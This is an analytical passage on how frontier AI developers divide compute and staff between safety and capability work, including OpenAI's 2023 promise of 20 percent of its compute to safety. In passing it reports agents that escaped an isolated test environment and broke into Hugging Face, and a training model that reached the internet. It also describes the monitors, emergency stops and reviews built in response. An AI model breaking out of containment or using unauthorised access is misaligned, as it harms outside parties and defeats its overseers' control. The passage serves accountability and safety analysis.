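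Such disputes are likely because demand has exceeded supply for much of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year. In May, Epoch found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them (study listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*). Prices per chip-hour had risen by about 30 percent since the start of the year.

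Cautious spending on compute can lead to a shortage, as it did at Anthropic. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "spending somewhat less than some of the other players" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). By May he was telling developers that rapid growth had greatly increased the company's need for compute (New York Times, quoted in Parekh, *AI*). Anthropic agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from xAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year, about twice what it spent on all its compute in 2025.

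A developer that can't rent enough capacity has to limit what customers can do or slow its own research. Customers bring in revenue immediately, and the draft prospectus said a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was necessary to stay competitive. It also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The same pressures weakened maintenance at Texas City, but managers can move chips within minutes. None of this proves that Anthropic took compute from its safety teams, and the company has published only one measurement of what they receive.

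### Anthropic's 6 percent

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was about 12 percent.

Anthropic called both figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Suppose a company uses 6 percent of its research compute purely for safety, 8 percent for both purposes equally, and 86 percent for capability. It would report a safety share of 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 10 percent if it split the shared compute in half, and 14 percent if it counted all the shared compute as safety. Anthropic has not said how much of its own compute was shared, so its range could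 be narrower or wider than in this example.

If the AI-led work is part of the research total, it can have used at most half of the research compute. Otherwise, the 12 percent of its compute that went to safety would alone exceed the 6 percent published for all research. The remaining research must then have had a safety share below 6 percent. A likely reason is that large training runs use many chips and mostly count as capability work.

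The 6 percent applies only to research compute, so the share of all Anthropic's compute was lower. A rough conversion into money is possible. Epoch's estimates for 2025 imply that research took about 60 percent of the company's spending on research and inference compute. That share has probably fallen, since revenue has grown enormously. With third-quarter spending of about $10 billion:

if research took 60 percent: $10 billion × 0.60 × 0.06 = $360 million

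if research took 40 percent: $10 billion × 0.40 × 0.06 = $240 million

On those assumptions, Anthropic used roughly $240 million to $360 million of compute on safety research in three months, or 2.4 to 3.6 percent of the total. This is a large sum by the standards of academic research. But the estimate assumes that the July week was typical, and a single week could easily include or miss an unusually large experiment. It also assumes that the whole $10 billion was for compute, although the reported figure includes other infrastructure.

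Measuring compute also misses some of the effort that goes into safety. Anthropic said that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For example, three researchers who spend a month looking for flaws in a safety argument might use almost no compute.

Anthropic chose which week to measure and classified the work itself. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor measurements like these, which would make future figures more reliable. It also intends to publish the measurements regularly, which would let outsiders see whether the safety share rises or falls. That trend may be more informative than the share in a single week, as long as Anthropic keeps its definitions the same.

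The draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, and it described the returns on that investment as unclear. It reported compute and infrastructure as a single expense, which came to $7.33 billion in 2025, more than half of the company's operating costs.

### Counting the people

In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist asked the leading developers how many people worked on safety. They declined to answer, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together had more than 11,000 employees.

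373 ÷ 11,000 = 3.4 percent

Anthropic accounted for 119 of them, almost a third. It said this estimate "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing the risks of advanced AI, because safety work is part of all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low. None of the three gave a figure of its own, and xAI did not reply.

The objection is reasonable, since many employees have titles, such as "member of technical staff", that don't describe their work. Glass.ai tried to allow for this by including people with vague titles. It also included temporary fellows and people who had taken part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults). Some of these people were not employees, so the count contains errors in both directions. But Glass.ai would have had to miss two thirds of the safety staff for the true share to reach even 10 percent.

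The March count is also out of date. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's blog commentary on the public prospectus. It would be meaningless to divide the 119 people found in March by that total, which would give 2.2 percent, because the company has presumably hired safety staff since then. Developers also moved people and compute towards safety and security during 2026, which a count from March can't reflect.

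The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked the companies directly. The survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) invited developers to name each team that worked mainly on technical safety research, describe its purpose and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. It told them to count each person only once. Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey:

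| Company | Answer about its teams | Number of staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two leaders and eight subteams or projects | None given |
| Anthropic | Several teams, including interpretability and safeguards | None given |
| Meta | Two teams | None given |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | None given |
| Z.ai | One "Safety Center" | "10+" |

Z.ai was the only company to give a headcount, and it described that team's work as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's restrictions. The survey asked companies to distinguish this work from research on future risks, and Z.ai did not describe anyone in its headcount as doing such research. OpenAI gave a long list but no headcount, so the list could represent 50 people or 500.

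Head counts don't measure influence either. According to the Bloomberg column, one person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its models' behaviour. That person may affect product safety more than a team of 20 whose recommendations nobody adopts.

### Counting publications and job adverts

Published research is easier to collect than staff lists. An informal analysis in January 2026 used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capability and other work. The share classified as safety work was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. The margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

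Readers quickly found that the analysis had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. They also found that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its main models, which lowers its safety share. The most serious problem is that developers rarely publish work that would help a competitor build a better model.

Publication counts are poor evidence of how a company divides its effort, because they also depend on what it chooses to publish. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 180 capability projects in a year, so that safety is 10 percent of its projects. If it publishes all the safety work and only 10 of the capability projects, two thirds of its publications are about safety. If it does the same research the next year but is more open about its products and publishes 40 capability projects, the safety share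 of its publications falls to one third. Anthropic's apparent decline could have a similar cause.

Job adverts reflect decisions about resources more directly, because a company normally advertises a post only after approving it. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of adverts from Anthropic and OpenAI, which a researcher could search for safety posts. Epoch's March 2026 analysis instead highlighted a fast increase in jobs related to selling products, according to its *Our latest work*.

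A count of safety adverts could still mislead, because one advert can cover several openings and a job that nobody can fill may stay on the list for months. A company with 30 open safety jobs might be expanding its safety work or failing to replace people who left. The archive could be more useful for comparing trends, such as whether a company's adverts for safety jobs grow as fast as those for sales jobs.

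### Why definitions change the answer

The estimates measure different things, so they would differ even if every company were completely open, and neither can be used to check the other. Glass.ai's 3.4 percent is a share of all employees at four companies, including those in sales and finance. Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute at one company.

The choice of which work to count as safety can matter even more. Consider an invented developer with 2,000 employees, of whom 800 work in research:

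| Team | Staff | Share of research compute | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling and understanding models | 60 | 2% | Counts | Counts |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 30 | 1% | Counts | Counts |
| Detecting misuse by customers | 90 | 1% | | Counts |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 120 | 12% | | Counts |
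| Information security | 140 | 0% | | Counts |
| Safety policy and legal compliance | 60 | 0% | | Counts |
| All other teams | 1,500 | 84% | | |
| **Share that counts as safety** | | | 4.5% of staff, 3% of compute | 25% of staff, 16% of compute |

The share of the company's 2,000 employees who work on safety is a quarter under the broad definition, which the company might cite, and 4.5 percent under the narrow one, which a critic might cite. The narrow definition counts only the 90 people in the first two teams, and dividing them by the company's 800 research staff instead of all employees would raise that share to 11 percent.

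The fourth team is the hardest to classify, and it uses three quarters of the compute counted under the broad definition. The developer would probably fund most of this team's work, and most of its information security, even without safety requirements.

Safety work done in product teams makes the count even less certain. If 300 of the company's other employees were engineers who each spent a tenth of their time on safety, together they would do as much safety work as 30 full-time people, which would raise the narrow total by a third. A LinkedIn search for safety staff would find none of them, which supports Anthropic's objection to the Glass.ai count. But work spread this thinly is also easy to postpone when a product is late, and postponing it leaves no vacancy for a manager to notice.

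The right definition depends on the question. Someone asking whether a developer is preparing for models much more capable than today's should use something close to the narrow definition, because the broad one would mostly measure the protection of current products. Someone concerned about fraud or self-harm among current users would reasonably include the team that detects misuse. Companies and critics could avoid much of the argument by publishing the rows of such a table instead of a single percentage, so readers could add up the rows they care about.

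*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to measure how AI companies divide their compute, in order to verify an agreed slowdown. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, its purpose, the person who ran it, and the model and data involved. It would then separate capability research from everything else and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute.

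Extra auditing could limit the error to an estimated 6 percent or so, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect the slowdown in the example. It would be much less useful for checking what share goes to safety, because an error of 6 percentage points would be as large as the entire share Anthropic reported for safety in its July week.

### The figures that remain unpublished

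No leading developer is known to publish how many people work on safety, even by its own definition, or how much it spends on safety each year. Apart from Anthropic's sample week, developers also don't report how much compute goes to safety research.

The most useful missing figure for judging whether developers fund their safety plans is the difference between planned and delivered resources. Anthropic's 6 percent figure covers what its researchers used in one week, but not what they had asked for or what managers had promised them. The published figure would be the same whether a safety team needed 6 percent and got it, or had been promised 12 percent and got half.

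## What AI safeguards cost in compute and delay

Adopting a safety requirement adds to an AI developer's running costs. The developer has to test each model before release, screen customers' requests and the model's answers, monitor models while they work, and keep risky experiments on isolated machines. If something goes wrong, it has to investigate, which may delay other work. Developers have published figures for only some of these costs. The usual measure is compute overhead, the extra compute a safeguard uses as a percentage of the compute used by the work it covers.

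### Screening requests and answers

Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models using classifiers, AI systems that sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of 23.7 percent for the 2025 version and about 1 percent for the 2026 version. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers estimated the older figure for ordinary chat by taking 1,000 random exchanges from the company's chat service, working out how many tokens each classifier would read or write, and calculating the cost.

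The cost rose before it fell. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the old pair of classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request, which cost about 50 percent more. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges, and moved to newer models and faster software. Together these changes cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Finally they added probes, simple calculations on numbers that Claude has already produced while writing its answer, and the total reduction reached about 40-fold. Applied to the original overhead, these factors give:

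one larger classifier: 23.7 × 1.5 = 35.6 percent

with a smaller classifier in front: 35.6 ÷ 5.4 = 6.6 percent

with probes: 35.6 ÷ 40 = 0.9 percent

The last line agrees with Anthropic's 1 percent. The other two are rough, because the successive versions protected different Claude models.

Probes saved so much compute because most of the remaining compute went to the smaller classifier. It used about a third as much per exchange as the larger one, but it processed every exchange and passed only about 10 percent to the larger one. If the smaller classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange and the larger one three, then 100 exchanges use 100 × 1 + 10 × 3 = 130 units, and the smaller classifier accounts for 77 percent of them.

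A classifier also inconveniences customers when it blocks a harmless request. The 2025 version refused about one extra harmless request in 260, and the 2026 version about one in 2,000.

*Exstill* (2026), which compares several developers' screening systems, concludes that nearly every design choice that saves time or compute makes something else worse. For example, OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety check in parallel with the answer so that users don't have to wait, but a user could then see harmful text before the check finishes.

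### Monitoring agents at work

An agent may work for hours and use other software, so monitoring it takes more compute than monitoring a chat. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a stricter monitoring system that uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors.

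The system starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. Unless staff establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company needs people on call as well as chips, and the 20 percent doesn't include their time.

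OpenAI said the overhead varies substantially between types of work. The figure also applies only to inference, which is part of a training run. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error, the developer uses some compute to generate the model's attempts and some to update the model. If the attempts used 60 percent of a run's compute, monitoring them would add 12 percent to the run's total compute.

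The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to a spokesperson, OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. The company did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors.

### From 20 percent of some work to a share of the whole

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, all in use, and must monitor the work on 30 percent of them at an overhead of 20 percent.

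extra demand: 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 percent

To keep doing the same work, the developer needs 106,000 chips. If it can't get any more, it has to fit the work and the monitoring into the fleet it has:

share of a fixed fleet: 0.06 ÷ 1.06 = 5.7 percent

If managers spread the cut evenly, monitoring takes about 5,700 chips and every team loses 5.7 percent of its compute. But managers may want to protect the 70,000 chips that do unmonitored work, such as answering customers. The monitored work and its monitors would then have to share the other 30,000 chips, with 25,000 for the work and 5,000 for the monitors. The research teams would lose a sixth of their compute, although the monitors would use only 5 percent of the fleet.

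The total depends heavily on how much work the developer monitors:

| Share of compute monitored | Extra demand | Share of a fixed fleet, if all work shrinks evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 60% | 12% | 10.7% |
| 100% | 20% | 16.7% |

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gave the correct figure and then wrote of dedicating "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to policing other models. Even a developer that monitored everything would use only a sixth of a fixed fleet for this. Still, the sums could be large. If OpenAI did monitor 30 percent of its work, 5.7 percent of the $50 billion it expected to spend on compute in 2026 would be about $2.8 billion a year.

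### Tests, investigations and isolated machines

Developers rarely publish what it costs to evaluate one model, and the recent figures mostly describe labour. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Those 24 person-months would cost $1 million at the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for the invented developer's testers. OpenAI also provides the compute. The protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment and discussions with employees, both of which take staff time.

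The $1 million covers Apollo's study of several models. Testing a single safeguard can also take a lot of work. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work for one person, trying to defeat the 2026 classifiers.

A developer may also have to design new tests for each generation of models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, while a limited group of employees was using it, in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests and add monitoring. A budget based on repeating the previous year's tests would not have covered this work.

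Investigating the Hugging Face breach probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute, according to experts quoted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). At $50 billion a year, OpenAI spends that much on compute in 42 minutes to just over two and a half hours. But the estimate dates from early August, before OpenAI had published a full technical account, and Forlini noted that the total was unknown. It also excludes the time of OpenAI's staff and of the outside groups that helped, including the security company CrowdStrike.

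The stricter environments probably cost far more than the investigation. OpenAI said making its research systems more secure had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. Right after the breach, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Engineers then checked each job before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were still waiting to move to the new environments.

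OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. This was sensible, because a general halt also stops the research that could show when it is safe to restart.

### What a delay gives up

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued.

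The cost of such a delay has several parts:

cost of delay = profit forgone + research help forgone + customers lost to rivals − value of other work done with the freed chips and staff

Suppose a company pauses training runs for two weeks, and the runs would have used 50,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour. The chip time is worth 50,000 × 336 hours × $2.50 = $42 million. If the company moves the chips to other jobs that are worth three quarters as much to it, it loses $10.5 million. During a compute shortage, other teams will usually have work waiting for the chips. Staff are harder to reassign, because an engineer who specialises in large training runs may not be much help with a product.

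The profit lost to a delay depends on whether later models are delayed too. If a model goes on sale two weeks late but its successor arrives on time, the company permanently loses two weeks of profit. If the successor is also two weeks late, much of the profit is only postponed. A short pause in training may not delay the next release at all. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause affected later ones.

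OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra affected sales more directly. The company had planned to release the model in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the model as an example of one that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Customers could still pay for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue the newer model would have earned.

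A new model can also speed up the developer's own research. If it let 1,000 researchers work 5 percent faster, a four-week delay would lose the equivalent of 1,000 × 4 × 0.05 = 200 weeks, or about four years, of one researcher's time. A company that withholds a model from customers but lets its staff use it keeps this benefit. If the company stops the model during training, it loses both the revenue and the research help.

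How much market position a developer loses by delaying depends on what its rivals do. A customer who signs a long contract with a competitor during the delay may not come back. In August Anthropic said its safeguards were good enough for it to continue without slowing down, though it too delayed some work that year. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. If every developer waited equally long, none would lose customers to the others, but each would still have idle researchers and postponed revenue.

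Public estimates of these costs are weak, mainly because nobody outside OpenAI knows what would have happened without the delay. The model might have sold badly, or needed another month of work for reasons unrelated to safety. Outsiders also don't know how many chips the paused runs would have used or what OpenAI used them for instead. OpenAI has a reason to overstate the cost, to persuade regulators that it takes safety seriously, and a reason to understate it, because investors considering a share offering would probably prefer to hear that it was small.

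### Safety reviews before a model can advance

OpenAI now requires a model to pass a safety review before it can advance to the next of three stages, under a process the company set out on 18 November 2026. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments, with no live internet access during frontier training. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, other people and organisations can use it. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage.

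The checks differ because the model gains more access as it advances. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it has less evidence of how the model behaves. Later, it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls over what the model can do. For Astra, OpenAI also introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before employees could use the model more widely.

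Reviews can also delay training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used for nuclear plants, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational.

Requiring a review before release gives managers a financial reason not to take chips from testers. If the invented developer had needed to finish its tests before release, its model would have been five weeks late. The missing 250,000 chip-hours would have cost $625,000. If the company lost $10 million in profit for each week of delay, it would have lost $50 million, so even a manager who cared only about profit would have given the testers their chips.

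OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, described the same pressure in August. She said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people are "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs meet the requirements. This gives researchers who want to restart their work a reason to help with the safeguards.

They also have a reason to argue for an easier review. OpenAI writes the standards and decides whether a model meets them. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight, but no outside body has to approve the decision. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the August effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and how hard alignment is to verify. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1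 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a product on safety grounds, though it is only one case.

### Whether safeguards get cheaper

Anthropic's classifiers are the best evidence that engineering can reduce a safeguard's overhead. Their overhead fell by more than 95 percent in about a year, and the newer system was also harder to defeat in Anthropic's tests. Developers can also avoid duplicate work by building one safeguard for all their projects. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI built an emergency stop into the system that runs its models, so individual projects don't need to build their own. It can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

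However, OpenAI's 20 percent is unlikely to fall to 1 percent in the same way. Anthropic's classifiers look for a limited range of harmful content in conversations, while OpenAI's monitors check long records of an agent's actions for theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's monitors also already use the main technique that reduced the compute Anthropic's classifiers need, which is to check everything with small, fast detectors and pass on only what looks suspicious, so the 20 percent presumably already includes that saving.

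OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring as its models have improved. Before the breach, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. In August it required monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all tool-using inference with Astra. By the end of October, monitoring also covered all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and most work with models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. *Exstill* adds that OpenAI monitors all tool use in Astra's external deployment, which takes significant compute.

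Britain's AI Security Institute also warns, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that capabilities across the industry have outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. Safeguards that once applied only to finished models would then have to cover training too.

Both claims can be true, because the extra compute that safeguards need depends on their overhead and on how much work they cover. If better engineering cuts the overhead from 20 to 10 percent while coverage grows from 30 to 80 percent of compute, the extra compute needed still rises from 6 to 8 percent. The cost of each safeguard will probably keep falling, but developers' total spending on safeguards seems likely to rise as long as they keep extending them to more work. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security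 work soon, which would save scarce staff time but use more compute.

Engineering may do less to shorten delays. OpenAI replayed records of the Hugging Face breach through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. The test was easy in one respect, since OpenAI had built the monitors after studying the breach. The monitors faced a live case on 20 September, when a model in training found a way onto the internet. They flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI still halted training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened its security.

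## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023, three years before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to safety research. Because the promise gave a figure, journalists and US senators could later ask whether the company had kept it. The answer depends partly on what the figure meant, which OpenAI never fully explained.

### The announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions. The team would focus on systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems.

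The Superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to expand the work. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

OpenAI stated the promise twice in the announcement, in slightly different words. In the opening paragraph, it introduced the team and dedicated 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to "this effort", so most readers would have assumed that the team would get the compute. Later, it said it would dedicate the 20 percent "over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment, and that it expected many teams to contribute. Under the second version, other teams working on the same problem could use some of the compute.

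### The team's ten months

The team received its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Kahn (2024) described this process in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, based on interviews with about six unnamed people who knew the team's work. Between budget rounds, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects. The sources said executives routinely refused the team's flex requests, and its total allocation never came close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the vice president of research delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

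The team would have had to win its compute in each of 16 quarterly budget rounds over four years, even though OpenAI had publicly promised it.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then rehired him. Sutskever was on the board and had voted for the dismissal. He never returned to work, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. According to the sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure its compute. But one source said the problems had existed from the beginning.

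Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike announced his the next day. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do, CNN (2024) reported. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told CNN that it had begun dissolving the team in the preceding weeks and was moving its members into other research groups, which it said would help achieve the team's goals. About 25 people were left on the team.

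Leike led the team and made his complaint under his own name, and Altman replied, agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". So it is fairly safe to conclude that the team was sometimes short of chips. But Leike gave no percentage. The claims that the allocation never approached 20 percent, and that particular executives refused requests, rest on Kahn's six unnamed sources, who feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Their agreement is better evidence than one person's word, though they may have shared a grievance. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and neither side has published records of chip use.

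### How much compute 20 percent was

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or, in the source's hypothetical example, 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Some of this confusion arises because "compute" can mean either chips or the work they do over time. Suppose the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. If the company reserved a fifth of them for the four years, researchers would get 20 units a year, or 80 in total. If it promised 20 units in total, they would get an average of 5 a year.

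The growth of OpenAI's fleet makes the choice even more important. Suppose capacity triples every year, which is about as fast as the company's spending on compute has grown recently:

| Time since the promise | Total capacity per year | A fifth of the 2023 fleet, held constant | 5 percent of the 2023 fleet each year | A fifth of the current fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 |
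| One year | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 60 |
| Two years | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 180 |
| Three years | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 540 |

After three years, someone who expected a fifth of the current fleet would be expecting 108 times as much compute as someone who expected 5 percent of the old fleet:

540 ÷ 5 = 108

If each level of capacity lasts a year, the company has 4,000 units over the four years. A fifth of the current fleet each year would come to 800 units. A fifth of the 2023 fleet would come to 80 units, or 2 percent of the total. The smallest version would come to 20 units, or 0.5 percent.

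It is also unclear how much compute OpenAI had secured in 2023, because it did not state the amount and may have counted chips contracted for later delivery. The South China Morning Post referred to the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could easily include future deliveries. If the promise covered those chips, 20 percent amounted to more than a fifth of the machines running in July 2023.

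Supplying most of the compute late would have suited the research plan, since running many automated researchers would take much more compute than early experiments. OpenAI also had until July 2027 to supply the full amount, so the small allocation that Kahn's sources described doesn't prove that the company broke the literal promise. However, a team waiting for most of its compute needs to know when it will arrive, and the source said nobody had told the team.

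OpenAI's later chip purchases can't explain the shortage either, because the sources compared the team's allocation with the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If anything, the new chips should have made it easier to spare some of the old ones.

### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In a US Senate letter (2024) dated 22 July, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to research on AI safety. If so, they asked it to describe the steps it was taking. If not, they asked what percentage it was dedicating instead. OpenAI could therefore answer yes without giving a figure.

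OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He maintained that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company, not only one team's. The next day Altman wrote of "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post reproduced by NDTV. Neither he nor Kwon said how much compute had gone to safety so far.

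The wording had changed in several ways since the announcement:

| | July 2023 | Kwon and Altman in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aligning superintelligence | Safety work across the company |
| Amount | 20 percent of the compute secured to date | In Altman's post, at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" |
| Period | The next four years | Multiple years in Kwon's letter, none in Altman's post |

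OpenAI was right that it never reserved all the compute for one team. But in 2023 it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it described the team's work as "in addition to" its existing work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse and bias. If the promise covers all safety work, much of what OpenAI was already doing would count towards it.

This broader purpose could make the promise very cheap to keep. Monitoring 30 percent of OpenAI's work would take about 5.7 percent of a fixed fleet, which in the fourth year of the example comes to:

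0.057 × 2,700 = 154 units a year

If monitoring counted as a safety effort, it would use 20 units of compute, enough to meet the smallest version of the promise, in less than seven weeks. It would use 80 units, equal to a fifth of the 2023 fleet for four years, in a little over six months. On this reading, OpenAI may well have kept its promise already, or be able to keep it by July 2027 without changing any plans. But it could do so without funding any of the superintelligence research it had promised to support.

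Altman left the words "secured to date" out of his post, so a reader who had not seen the original announcement might wrongly think that a fifth of OpenAI's current compute went to safety.

### What the promise left out

A fixed share always leaves room for dispute over the total and over which work counts, but OpenAI could have prevented most of this argument with a few more sentences. Suppose it had 10,000 chips in July 2023. Each chip provides 8,760 chip-hours a year, so a fifth of the fleet would provide:

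0.20 × 10,000 × 8,760 = 17.5 million chip-hours a year

| Missing term | What OpenAI could have written |
|---|---|
| Base | The share applies to the 10,000 chips in use on 5 July 2023 |
| Schedule | Researchers get 17.5 million chip-hours a year for four years, and the company makes up any shortfall in the next quarter |
| Owner | A named executive can release the chips without asking the product teams |
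| Rule for conflicts | Product work can displace the research only with the board's written approval |
| Public reporting | The company publishes planned and delivered compute every quarter |

The lack of an owner probably hurt the team more than any other omission. Leike was responsible for the research but, according to the sources, had to ask other executives for chips. Sutskever had the personal standing to argue for compute. The team lost that advantage when he stopped coming to work, whereas it would have kept a formal right to the chips.

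Naming an executive in writing as responsible for the promise would not have been enough without a rule for conflicts. An executive who also had to meet a product deadline could give the team its chips in January and take them back in March. The rule would require her to explain that decision to the board before the research stopped.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason not to publish the size of its fleet, since competitors could use the figure to estimate what it could train. But it could have published the share of the promised compute that researchers had used. For example, reporting that they had used 3 percent of the four-year total after nine months would not have revealed how many chips OpenAI had. An outside auditor could have checked the calculation in private. Employees and senators could then have asked why researchers had used so little, and OpenAI could have explained whether it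 expected to supply most of the compute later.

The best schedule is harder to specify, because a rigid one could waste chips that the team was not yet ready to use. The company could avoid this by letting researchers postpone their share, provided that the researchers made that decision, not the people who wanted the chips. The company would also need to adjust postponed shares for newer hardware, because a chip-hour in 2027 could do more work than one in 2023.

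### After the team closed

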